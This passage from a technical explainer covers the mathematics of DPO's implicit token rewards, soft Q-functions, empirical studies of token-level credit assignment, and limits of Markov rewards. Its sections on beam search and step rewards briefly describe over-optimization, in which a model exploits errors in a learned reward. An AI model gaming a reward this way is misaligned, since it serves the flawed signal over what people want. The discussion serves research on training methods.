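$$V^*(x,a)=\log\!\big(\tfrac12e^{2}+\tfrac12e^{0}\big)=1.434.$$

After *b*, both choices score 1, so V*(x, b) = 1. At the prompt,

$$V^*(x)=\log\!\big(\tfrac12e^{1.434}+\tfrac12e^{1}\big)=1.240,$$

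which matches log Z.

| State | Token | Q* | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | 0.741 | 0.607 | 0.194 |
| x | b | 0.307 | 0.393 | −0.240 |
| (x, a) | a | 1.307 | 0.881 | 0.566 |
| (x, a) | b | −0.693 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| (x, b) | a | 0.307 | 0.500 | 0 |
| (x, b) | b | 0.307 | 0.500 | 0 |

Both first tokens lead to the same average score under the reference model, but the optimal policy prefers *a* because it can then favor the higher-scoring second token. The soft value after *a* lies between the average score of 1 and the best score of 2, and β determines where. At β = 0.1 it would be 1.93, close to the best score, and at β = 10 it would be 1.05, close to the average.

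The implicit rewards for the two tokens of aa are 0.194 and 0.566. They add up to 0.760, which is the response's score of 2 minus 1.240, the amount subtracted from the score of every response to the prompt. For ab the rewards are 0.194 and −1.434, so the whole difference of 2 between the best and worst responses comes from the second token, where they diverge.

Like the advantages under a fixed policy, these implicit rewards stay the same however we divide the score among the tokens. Weighting the tokens differently requires more information. In *2D-DPO* (2024), Li, He and colleagues used GPT-4 to score each sentence for qualities such as correctness and safety, then multiplied the log-ratios of its tokens by the score. With Qwen2-7B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 30.3 percent, compared with 29.4 percent for ordinary DPO. The difference is smaller than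 the reported margin of error of about 2 points.

### One reward for each Q-function

Lemma 1 of *From r to Q* states that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level MDP when the reference model and β are fixed. Every function that assigns a number to each token in each state is the optimal soft Q-function of exactly one reward.

We compute the Q-function from a reward by working backward from the end of the response. A token that ends the response has no future value, so its Q-value is r + β log π_ref. Once we know the Q-values of all tokens in a state, the logarithmic formula gives the state's soft value, which we use to compute the Q-value of the token that leads to that state. Because responses have a maximum length, the calculation reaches the prompt in finitely many steps, without estimating any values.

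Two different rewards cannot produce the same Q-function. Suppose they did, and choose a step where the rewards differ but no later step does. All rewards after that step agree, so the soft values of the next state agree as well. The two Q-values at that step must then differ by exactly the difference in reward, which contradicts the assumption. In the other direction, any Q-function yields a reward by subtraction: calculate V from Q, then set r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(s′). ∎

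The proof relies on text never returning to an earlier state. In an undiscounted process with a single state and a single action that leads back to it, the Bellman equation has no unique solution. If the action's reward is 1, the equation is V = 1 + V, which has no solution. If the reward is 0, the equation is V = V, and every number is a solution. A discount of 0.9 would give each case a unique solution, V = 10 in the first and V = 0 in the second.

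Earlier work used such a discount. In 2022, Garg and colleagues recovered rewards from Q-functions by inverting the Bellman equation, in order to learn from demonstrations. Hejna and Sadigh did the same to learn from preferences. According to Rafailov and colleagues, these methods needed γ < 1 and a separate reinforcement-learning loop. In 2023, Watson and colleagues derived the log-ratio of two policies as a "coherent" reward, also for imitation learning. *From r to Q* applies these results to text generation without a discount, and shows that the log-ratio reward predicts the same preferences as the original reward.

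Lemma 1 doesn't strictly need a tree, because its proof still works if paths merge, as long as none of them loops. The cancelling sum, however, requires that the chosen token determine the next state. If a model calls a search tool, the Bellman equation contains the average value over possible search results, while the sum along a response contains the value after the result the model received. The difference doesn't cancel, so the DPO formula would partly credit the model for lucky results.

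### Which rewards share a policy

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper extends the equivalence classes of the 2023 paper to tokens. Two token-level rewards now count as equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping, which moves reward between steps. The theorem says that every class contains a reward of the form

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

for some model π. The proof uses V* as the potential. Shaping any reward r with V* gives the implicit reward, and the totals of all responses to a prompt shift equally, by −V*(s₁). The optimal policy and the predicted comparisons therefore stay the same.

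Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can learn the optimal policy for any token-level reward, as long as the compared responses start from the same prompt and run to completion. Their phrase "any possible dense reward function" means any reward up to equivalence.

The equivalence classes also correspond to shifts in the network's logits. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax divides out the common factor, but it changes the Q-function and therefore the reward that Lemma 1 assigns. In the tree, adding 3 to both logits after *a* raises V*(x, a) by 3. The reward for the first *a* then falls by 3 and the reward for each second token rises by 3, so the terminal reward for aa, 0 and then 2, becomes the misleading −3 and then 5. Adding a number to both logits at the prompt instead raises the total reward of every response by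 that number.

So the reward calculated from the logits depends partly on numbers that do not affect what the model writes. A model's soft value has the same problem, but the implicit reward avoids it by depending only on probabilities. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty by minus the log-sum-exp of a frozen model's logits, which is minus the soft value at β = 1. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average of this measure over the tokens that specify moves had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the rewards varied within a group of attempts. The common shift in the logits may therefore carry some information after ordinary training, but the theory gives no reason to expect this, since another network could have any shift and write the same text.

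### Energy-based models

The formula for the optimal policy is older than DPO and comes from statistical physics. An *energy-based model* assigns every object x an energy E(x) and a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), so objects with lower energy are more likely. In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), Dai and Du treat rewards as energies with the opposite sign. They use the term *residual energy-based model* for a model that multiplies a base distribution by exp(−E), and they include KL-regularized policies in this class. For DPO, the base distribution is the reference model and the energy of a response is −R/β.

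Earlier work had also connected such models with language models. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes a sequence model as a policy that adds one symbol at a time and whose states are the unfinished sequences. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) defines an energy using the freedom to add the same constant to every softmax input without changing the output.

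*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves a correspondence much like Lemma 1, starting from the chain rule of probability. Any distribution over complete responses determines the probability of each next token. That probability is the total for all responses that begin with the text so far plus that token, divided by the total for all responses that begin with the text so far. In the tree, aa and ab have probabilities of 0.5344 and 0.0723, so the probability of starting with *a* is 0.607, which matches the result from the soft Bellman equation. The soft value at a state is, up to the factor β, the logarithm of the normalizing constant over all continuations from that state.

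With a vocabulary of size V and responses of up to T tokens, calculating rewards from a given Q-function takes about V × T steps per response, according to Blondel and colleagues. Calculating the Q-function from given rewards takes about V^T steps, because it requires the value of every possible continuation. Calculating a reward from a trained model is therefore easy, but constructing the optimal model for a given reward is infeasible, so training has to approximate that model.

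The guarantee for the approximation is weak for long texts. If no Q-value is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the trained model and the ideal one is at most 2Tε for a text of T tokens. With β = 1, an error of 0.01 per token and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which would permit very different distributions. The experiments confirm the exact correspondence only for tiny synthetic models, where a program can add up all possible sequences.

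The same paper responds to the objection that predicting one token at a time prevents a model from planning. At the optimum, each token's Q-value already includes the value of everything that could follow it. Blondel and colleagues therefore argue that the difficulty is in reaching the optimum, since the network has to estimate the value of every possible continuation from the preceding text alone.

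### What a Q-function implies about goals

The slogan applies to every language model, not only those trained with DPO, because for any logits Lemma 1 gives a reward under which they are the optimal soft Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues point this out and add that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates example answers. In that result, the logits equal the Q-values of an implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the state.

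A network with random weights is also optimal for some reward. Suppose it starts with *a* 30 percent of the time in the four-response tree. Relative to the reference model, the implicit reward is log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for *a* and log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for *b*. The network is exactly optimal for this reward because we calculated the reward from the network's own probabilities. We could calculate such a reward for any other set of positive probabilities.

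Being an optimal soft Q-function is therefore no evidence that a model has a goal. People usually attribute a goal to something when a simple aim explains many of its choices and predicts new ones. The implicit reward contains a separate number for each token in each state, as many as the policy itself, and nobody can calculate it for a new prompt until the model has produced its probabilities. A short rule that reproduced the log-ratios across thousands of prompts and predicted them on new ones would be evidence of a consistent aim, but Lemma 1 doesn't imply that such a rule exists.

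The reward also depends on the reference model and β, not only on the model itself. In the tree example, the policy that is optimal for the scores 2, 0, 1 and 1 with a uniform reference model and β = 1 is also optimal for 4, 0, 2 and 2 with the same reference model and β = 2. If we use the policy itself as the reference model, it is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. All three descriptions are mathematically correct, and the model's output probabilities are the same under each.

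A network can be described as a Q-function without calculating future outcomes internally. For example, a lookup table of arbitrary probabilities satisfies Lemma 1 without any calculation. Evidence of foresight would have to come from successful training on a particular reward. If a model learned to start with *a* 60.7 percent of the time because of the scores in the tree, its first choice would reflect the score of 2 available one token later. The match between the known reward and the learned probabilities would then be informative, whereas a reward derived from those probabilities always matches them.

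### Whether training recovers what people want

DPO is meant to produce a policy that is optimal under the reward behind people's choices, not just under some reward. This requires that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the comparisons cover enough different responses, that the network can represent the optimal policy, and that training finds it. None of these conditions follows from Lemma 1 or Theorem 1. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how closely the learned advantage matches that of the true reward.

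Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "crucial guarantee" that the policy "inevitably approaches" the optimal one as the learned advantage approaches the optimal advantage. This is correct but adds little, because the learned advantage is just the log-ratio of the policy's probabilities, so if one is right, the other is too. Whether either becomes right depends on the data and the training.

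Coverage is a problem even in the four-response tree. Suppose people compare only aa with ab, many times, and choose aa 88 percent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the probability of aa is e², or about 7.4, times that of ab. The optimal policy satisfies this condition, but so does a policy that gives aa a probability of 0.0088, ab 0.0012, and ba and bb 0.495 each. This second policy rarely writes aa, the best response, yet its loss is just as low. It is also an optimal soft Q-function, but for a reward that ranks ba and bb far above aa.

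A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons would have the same gap, since they include no judgment about ba or bb. In both methods, the values assigned to ba and bb depend on how the network generalizes. PPO at least generates new responses and scores them with the reward model, while DPO in its basic form trains only on the recorded pairs.

DPO can also overfit when the data set contains only one judgment per pair. The loss for a pair keeps falling as the difference between the two implicit rewards grows. A network flexible enough to fit every pair separately can therefore always lower the loss by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty in the original objective then no longer limits this change. Li and colleagues mention IPO, a variant of DPO that adds a regularization term to reduce overfitting.

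The token rewards also change during training, while the mathematical identity holds throughout. At the first step the model equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the model is optimal for that reward. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of the implicit token rewards over a training run. The ranking of tokens grew closer to the final ranking during training, but the 20 percent of tokens with the largest rewards overlapped only partly with the final top 20 percent. Each checkpoint was an optimal soft Q-function for its own implicit reward, so we cannot use the identity to determine which checkpoint, if any, gives the right credit to each token.

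## Finding the wrong words in a summary: do implicit token rewards carry information?

The best-known example of DPO assigning credit to individual tokens is a summary of a Reddit post about a job interview. In the correct summary, the applicant named a salary of 38k to 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level position. Rafailov and colleagues changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then calculated the implicit reward of every token in both versions. The model was Pythia 2.8B, trained with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries. The rewards changed at the altered salary and job title, while the other tokens, including those between the two errors, kept similar values.

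The comparisons recorded only which of two complete summaries people preferred, not which words were wrong. But Rafailov and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative. They show a few summaries with coloured tokens and do not measure how often the implicit reward identifies an error.

The offer of 250k may also get a low implicit reward simply because it is unlikely after a request for 38k to 45k. A low probability isn't enough by itself, because the log-ratio is zero when the trained and reference models assign a token the same probability. But DPO might make a model more confident in general, which would lower the probability of all unlikely tokens. If training only raised every reference probability to the power 1.2 and rescaled, a token with a reference probability of 0.001 would get a log-ratio 1.24 lower than a token with a probability of 0.5 in the same state, whether or not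 it was accurate. Inserting an unusual but correct word into the summary would help show whether the low reward reflects the error or only the token's low probability.

### What a token's implicit reward measures

When the reward is terminal and the policy is optimal, the implicit reward of any token before the last is the change in soft value when that token appears. It measures how much the token changed the expected outcome, which can differ greatly from how much the response depends on the token.

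Suppose a model is writing the warning "You should never mix bleach and ammonia". The reference model gives "never" a probability of 0.99 and "always" a probability of 0.01, and the finished answer scores 1 with "never" and 0 with "always". With β = 1, the soft value before the choice is log(0.99e + 0.01) = 0.994, so the implicit reward is 0.006 for "never" and −0.994 for "always". The reward for "never" is almost zero, even though replacing it with "always" would ruin the answer, because the soft value before the choice already included the likely good outcome.

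The two rewards differ by exactly 1, whatever the reference probabilities are. Comparing alternative tokens in the same state therefore shows how much the choice matters. Comparisons between tokens at different places in a response are harder to interpret, because an important but predictable word can get a smaller reward than a minor word that the reference model rarely chooses.

For the same reason, a low reward should appear where an error first becomes hard to avoid. If a maths solution goes irreparably wrong in its second line, an exact implicit reward drops there, and the wrong answer at the end receives almost no further penalty.

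### Searching for more probable summaries

Rafailov and colleagues also tested the theory through search. Some programs generate text by exploring several continuations and using a reward model and a value function to choose among them. The cancelling sum from the DPO derivation also works for a partial response, once we include β log π_ref for each token and the soft value at the end:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_{K+1})=V^*(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{K}\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t).$$

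The value at the prompt is the same for every continuation, so the text with the highest total is also the text to which the optimal policy assigns the highest probability. *Beam search* approximates the search for this text by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial responses, called beams, after each token.

The test used Pythia 2.8B models trained with three values of β and 256 held-out prompts from the Reddit data. GPT-4 compared each generated summary with the human-preferred summary from the data set. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization, in which a search exploits errors in the learned reward.

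These results fit the theory but provide little evidence about individual tokens, because beam search ranks texts by their total log-probability. Beam search can also improve the output of models that have had no preference training, so running the same search on the reference model would be a useful comparison. Each additional token can only lower a text's probability, so the longer summaries might result from how the search program compares texts of different lengths as well as from the learned reward.

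### Why preferred responses become less probable

DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses in its own data. This looks like a failure, since the loss rewards a larger gap between preferred and rejected responses. The gap does grow, but because the rejected responses fall faster. Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by averaging the implicit reward over responses from the reference model:

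$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative whenever the two models differ. Engineers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. Their average implicit reward therefore has to go down.

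The four-response tree shows that this can happen even at the exact optimum. Suppose people compare ba, which scores 1, with ab, which scores 0, and choose ba. The optimal policy nevertheless lowers the probability of ba from 0.25 to 0.197, and that of ab to 0.072. The lost probability goes to aa, the best response, which wasn't in this comparison. Averaged over all four responses, the implicit reward is −0.24.

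In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell when the model was first trained to imitate the preferred ones. Without that step, the average showed little trend and the preferred summaries kept a positive implicit reward. The explanation therefore accounts for the direction of the change, but it doesn't guarantee that the lost probability goes to something better, which is what happens in the tree. Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO could lower the probability of all the recorded responses in favour of text outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

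The equation also holds for the next token in each state, so zero doesn't separate good tokens from bad ones in the colours of the job-interview summary. In the tree, starting with *b* has an implicit reward of −0.240, although both responses that start with *b* score 1, which is the average for the whole tree.

### Giving PPO a reward at every token

A stronger test is whether training improves when it uses the token rewards. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, first trained a model with DPO and then used its implicit rewards in PPO, a method they call Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). The reward for each token is

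$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the last token also receives the score of a separate reward model. The second term is the usual KL penalty. The method assumes that a response's reward is a sum of token rewards and that the DPO model is close enough to the optimal policy to supply them. Any sequence-level reward meets the first condition, since a terminal reward is already such a sum, so the second condition carries the weight.

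Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of compared answers to general requests. They also moved the rewards to other positions to find out where the benefit came from. The table gives win rates in percent. Those on AlpacaEval 2, another test of general requests, are corrected for length, and those on Arena-Hard are corrected for style.

| Method | When the DPO reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
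|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Not used | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | At each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO by sentence | At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| Delayed reward | At the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Shaping only | At each token, with its total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO and the delayed version give each response the same total reward, so they have the same best policy. The difference of about 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7 on Arena-Hard must come from how well PPO learned within limited training. Sentence-level rewards scored between the two.

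The shaping-only version subtracts the DPO model's total at the end, leaving only the separate reward model's score. It did about as well as RTO, so Zhong and colleagues attribute the improvement to shaping rather than to a better overall score. RTO also matched PPO's final result with about one eighth of the data.

This is the best evidence here that implicit token rewards contain useful information. The comparison with plain PPO is less controlled because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one. These runs also don't separate the benefit of how DPO divides the reward among tokens from the benefit of having some reward before the end. Giving every token an equal share of the total reward would be a good control.

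Zhong and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect faster learning from token rewards. Suppose a vocabulary has A tokens, every response has H tokens, and a token's reward is its log-probability under some strong model. With only total rewards, a learner may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one. With token rewards, it can abandon an unfinished response as soon as the running total falls below what the best response must reach, because log-probabilities are never positive and so the total can't rise again. If the best response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ), where ξ is smaller than H, A^(ξ+1) attempts are enough. For A = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1, that means 4 attempts instead of 8.

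The saving depends on this particular division of the reward among tokens. A terminal reward with the same totals would save nothing. The proof therefore shows that good token rewards could produce the saving, but whether DPO provides them has to be tested in the experiments.

### Training on selected tokens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, used implicit rewards to decide which tokens to train on. They first had GPT-4 assign rewards to the tokens in 1,000 samples from an instruction-following data set, and found that about 36 percent of the tokens accounted for 80 percent of the reward in preferred responses. Their method, SePO, trains a small model with DPO and uses it to score the tokens in a larger data set. A second model, often much larger, then trains only on the highest-scoring 30 percent of tokens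 in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring 30 percent in rejected ones.

Like RTO, SePO treats the response's reward as a sum of token rewards. It also assumes that a few tokens account for most of the sum and that a small model can find them. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model selecting the tokens, SePO gave LLaMA2-Chat-13B a win rate of 15.5 percent on Arena-Hard, compared with 13.5 percent for DPO and 14.7 percent for SimPO, which uses a similar loss but trains on every token. In maths and coding, SePO won only 40 percent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning the model is supposed to learn.

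The small margin over SimPO isn't strong evidence that SePO selects the right tokens. The effect of the scoring model's quality is more informative, because that quality wouldn't matter if the choice of tokens made no difference. When Yang and colleagues trained the scoring model on less than 40 percent of the data, the tiny chat model that learned from its selections did worse than before training. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B and 13B, the corresponding thresholds were 50 and 70 percent. Larger scoring models also helped. With Pythia-6.9B as the student, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9 points higher with a 1.4-billion-parameter scorer than with a 70-million-parameter one.

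### Step rewards from final answers

For maths, researchers often want a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the result. Step labels are expensive. A common way to get them automatically is to sample several continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for step labels by training a model on final answers alone, with its reward written as a log-ratio. The reward for a step is then the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The training loss can be DPO's, but a loss that uses simple right-or-wrong labels also works, so the data need not come in pairs.

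Their main theorem concerns the sum of the log-ratios so far:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{R_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\,\Big|\,y_1,\dots,y_t\Big],$$

where R_θ is the implicit reward of the complete solution and the average runs over the reference model's continuations. In the tree, the right-hand side after the first *a* is log(½e^0.760 + ½e^(−1.240)) = 0.194, the implicit reward of that token.

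Like the soft value, this quantity lies between the average and the maximum over the continuations. Yuan and colleagues argue that it could therefore be more accurate than estimates from sampling, which tend to be too low when they use the average and too high when they use the maximum.

Like Lemma 1, the equation holds for any language model, trained or not, as long as the reference model gives every continuation a nonzero probability. It guarantees only that the step rewards agree with the model's own scores for complete solutions.

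Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They then used it to choose among many solutions to the same problem, scoring each solution by its worst step. This worked better than their version of Math-Shepherd, a process reward model that relies on sampled continuations, and by the paper's count it used less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results.

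This shows that the scores help choose a solution, but not necessarily that they find the step where a bad one goes wrong. Another of the paper's results makes the theoretical reading less certain. Leaving out the reference model caused little or no loss of accuracy when the scoring model was built from a strong model that had already had preference training. Without a reference model, a step's score is its log-probability, which no longer equals a change in soft value. Part of the benefit may therefore come from preferring solutions to which the trained model assigns high probability.

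Other methods divide the credit for a final answer differently. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several that don't need step labels, including some that use a model's evaluation of its own reasoning. *FreePRM* (2025) first labels every step correct if the final answer is correct, and incorrect otherwise. Many of these labels are wrong because a wrong solution usually contains some good steps, so the method adds a third, uncertain category to account for the errors.

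According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) calculates advantages from the log-ratios at each reinforcement learning update, whereas earlier work had used them only to evaluate finished models. The labels still come only from final outcomes, so PRIME assumes, as Yuan and colleagues do, that a model trained to score complete solutions also gives useful scores to their parts.

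When imperfect step rewards are added up, their errors accumulate, and the model can learn to produce steps that receive undeservedly high rewards, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. The PURE method therefore gives most of the weight to the lowest-scoring step instead of assuming that a response's value is a sum. This treats a solution as only as good as its worst step, much as Yuan and colleagues do when they choose among solutions.

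### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar text

All these methods use implicit rewards on text that people haven't compared, so it matters how well the rewards generalize. Two studies compared implicit rewards with the scores from an explicit reward model, which calculates a single score from the network's internal representation of the whole response.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models with Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference data sets, then tested how often it ranked the preferred response first on held-out examples from that set and on five other sets. The two kinds of model did about equally well on the held-out examples, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of the experiments. On the other sets, the explicit model was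 ahead in more than 90 percent, and the implicit models had a mean drop in accuracy of 3 percent and a maximum drop of 7 percent.

Such a difference can affect the finished language model. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO on new responses from Gemma-2B, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to choose the preferred response in each pair. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with explicit rewards and to 11.1 percent with implicit rewards.

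In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause by comparing reward models built from the same language model with the same data and loss, so that only the formula for the reward differed.

Their theory first considers responses of one token and assumes that the network's internal representations stay fixed. Write h for the representation of the prompt and u_v for the vector of weights that produces the logit of token v. For a preferred token w and a rejected token l,

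$$\log\pi(w\mid x)-\log\pi(l\mid x)=(u_w-u_l)\cdot h.$$

The softmax's normalizing term cancels, so training changes only the weights of w and l. Two tokens that never appeared in the data start with equal implicit rewards and stay equal, so the model can rank them no better than chance. An explicit reward model instead learns a direction in the space of representations. If "Yes" and "Certainly" have similar representations, what the model learns about one also applies to the other.

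With longer responses, the implicit reward can even move the wrong way. Different wordings that fit the same place share a fixed total probability, so making one more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely. Razin and colleagues showed this using prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They trained on four agreeing responses, always preferred, and four disagreeing ones. Both kinds of reward model ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the implicit models had almost completely reversed the ranking. This effect may also contribute to the falling likelihoods of preferred responses, which Razin had earlier analysed as an optimization problem.

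Tests on ordinary data were less extreme. The table shows average accuracy in percent for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out examples | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH, a set of maths solutions | Held-out examples | 97.1 | 97.2 |
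| RewardMATH | Maths from another test set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | General requests and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did much worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better when a model trained on general requests had to judge maths and code. The theory doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the question open. The advantage is consistent with an earlier observation by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO models performed well on the reasoning tasks in RewardBench, a test for reward models.

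The study also tested other explanations for the gap, including that an implicit reward model must learn to write good responses, which can be harder than recognizing them. Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to. The model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so a correct answer that starts with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can remain practically impossible to generate.

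An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. They are easy to check but hard to find. An implicit reward model built on Pythia-1B distinguished correct from incorrect routes with 99.3 percent accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, yet it never generated a correct route. The researchers also trained explicit models on the representations of all intermediate tokens, and implicit models without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap.

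### Dividing a score that comes from elsewhere

These accuracy tests check the total reward for a complete response. If the total is wrong, at least some of the token rewards are wrong, but even a correct total can be badly divided among the tokens. The tests still weaken the case for reading a low token reward as a judgment about meaning, because a word's reward can reflect which words happened to appear in the preferred responses.

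The results are compatible with RTO's success. In its shaping-only version, the explicit reward model determines each response's total reward, and the DPO model affects only when that reward arrives. Mistakes in the DPO model's token rewards can slow learning or make it noisier, but they can't change which policy is best. They can when the implicit reward is used to rank new responses, as in Lin and colleagues' extra rounds of DPO.

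Implicit token rewards are therefore reasonably well supported as a training aid, at least when they come from models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the largest used to supply them in these experiments. There is much less evidence that they identify the wrong words in a text. Researchers could test this directly by marking the errors in many summaries, then comparing how often the tokens with the lowest rewards are errors with how often the tokens least likely under the reference model are. They could then reword each summary and repeat the count, because implicit rewards have proved least reliable when the wording changes.

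## A robot that must always move in the same direction: tasks no Markov reward expresses

The methods so far divide a score among tokens or extract a division from a trained model. They assume that some reward describes what people want. Richard Sutton proposed a broad version of this assumption, the *reward hypothesis*, which states that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Abel and colleagues tested it for Markov rewards by looking for tasks that no such reward can express.

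### Three ways to state a task

They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who only maximizes reward. Alice can state her task in three forms:

- A *set of acceptable policies* sorts all policies into good and bad.
- A *policy ordering* ranks policies, though it may leave some of them unranked.
- A *trajectory ordering* ranks individual runs of a fixed length. It can convey a task such as reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

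These forms can include more detail than a single goal. Bob can't tell from "Reach the exit quickly" whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still, but a policy ordering can rank the two.

A reward expresses a task if the returns it produces satisfy the task's constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, this normally means that all acceptable policies share the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one. For the two orderings, the returns must follow the required order.

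The paper makes six assumptions. Rewards are Markov and contain no randomness. Policies are deterministic, so they always choose the same action in the same state. The environment has finitely many states and actions. The discount is part of the environment, so Alice can't adjust it. Only returns from the start state count. It doesn't matter how quickly Bob learns.

Under these assumptions, Abel and colleagues prove that each form of task includes at least one task, in some environment, that no Markov reward expresses. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates this result by informally describing it as though every finite environment had such a task. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a policy is just a choice of action, and a reward can put the two actions in either order or make them equal.

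### One direction on a grid

Suppose a robot moves on a grid and the state is only its position. The task accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down.

If the robot may start in any cell, a reward that made all four policies optimal would make all four moves equally good in every cell. A policy that moves right in one cell and up in the next would then also be optimal, even though it changes direction. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make the general argument that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is itself optimal. Similarly, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would do just as well.

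The argument works only if several of the acceptable policies pass through the same cells. If the robot always starts in the same cell and never slips, the four policies follow separate lines and share only that cell. A reward can then subtract a point for every turn, for example by penalizing any move except right in the cells to the right of the start. Every straight run would score higher than every run with a turn.

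Strictly speaking, the task fails even then, but only because of cells the robot never reaches. A policy that moves right along the robot's row but would move up in some distant cell isn't one of the four acceptable policies, yet it has the same return as "always right". Abel and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with an environment whose second state the robot never enters. The failure seems harmless in practice, since the two policies produce identical behaviour.

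### Two states, opposite actions

The other, more serious failure involves a robot that alternates between a left state s₀ and a right state s₁, whichever of two actions, a₁ or a₂, it takes. A policy is acceptable if and only if it takes different actions in the two states. If πᵢⱼ is the policy that takes aᵢ in s₀ and aⱼ in s₁, then π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable, and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not.

Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two states. With γ = 0.9, they are 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 and 0.9 + 0.9³ + … = 4.74. The return of a policy is

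$$V(\pi_{ij})=d_0\,r(s_0,a_i)+d_1\,r(s_1,a_j),$$

and therefore

$$V(\pi_{11})+V(\pi_{22})=V(\pi_{12})+V(\pi_{21}),$$

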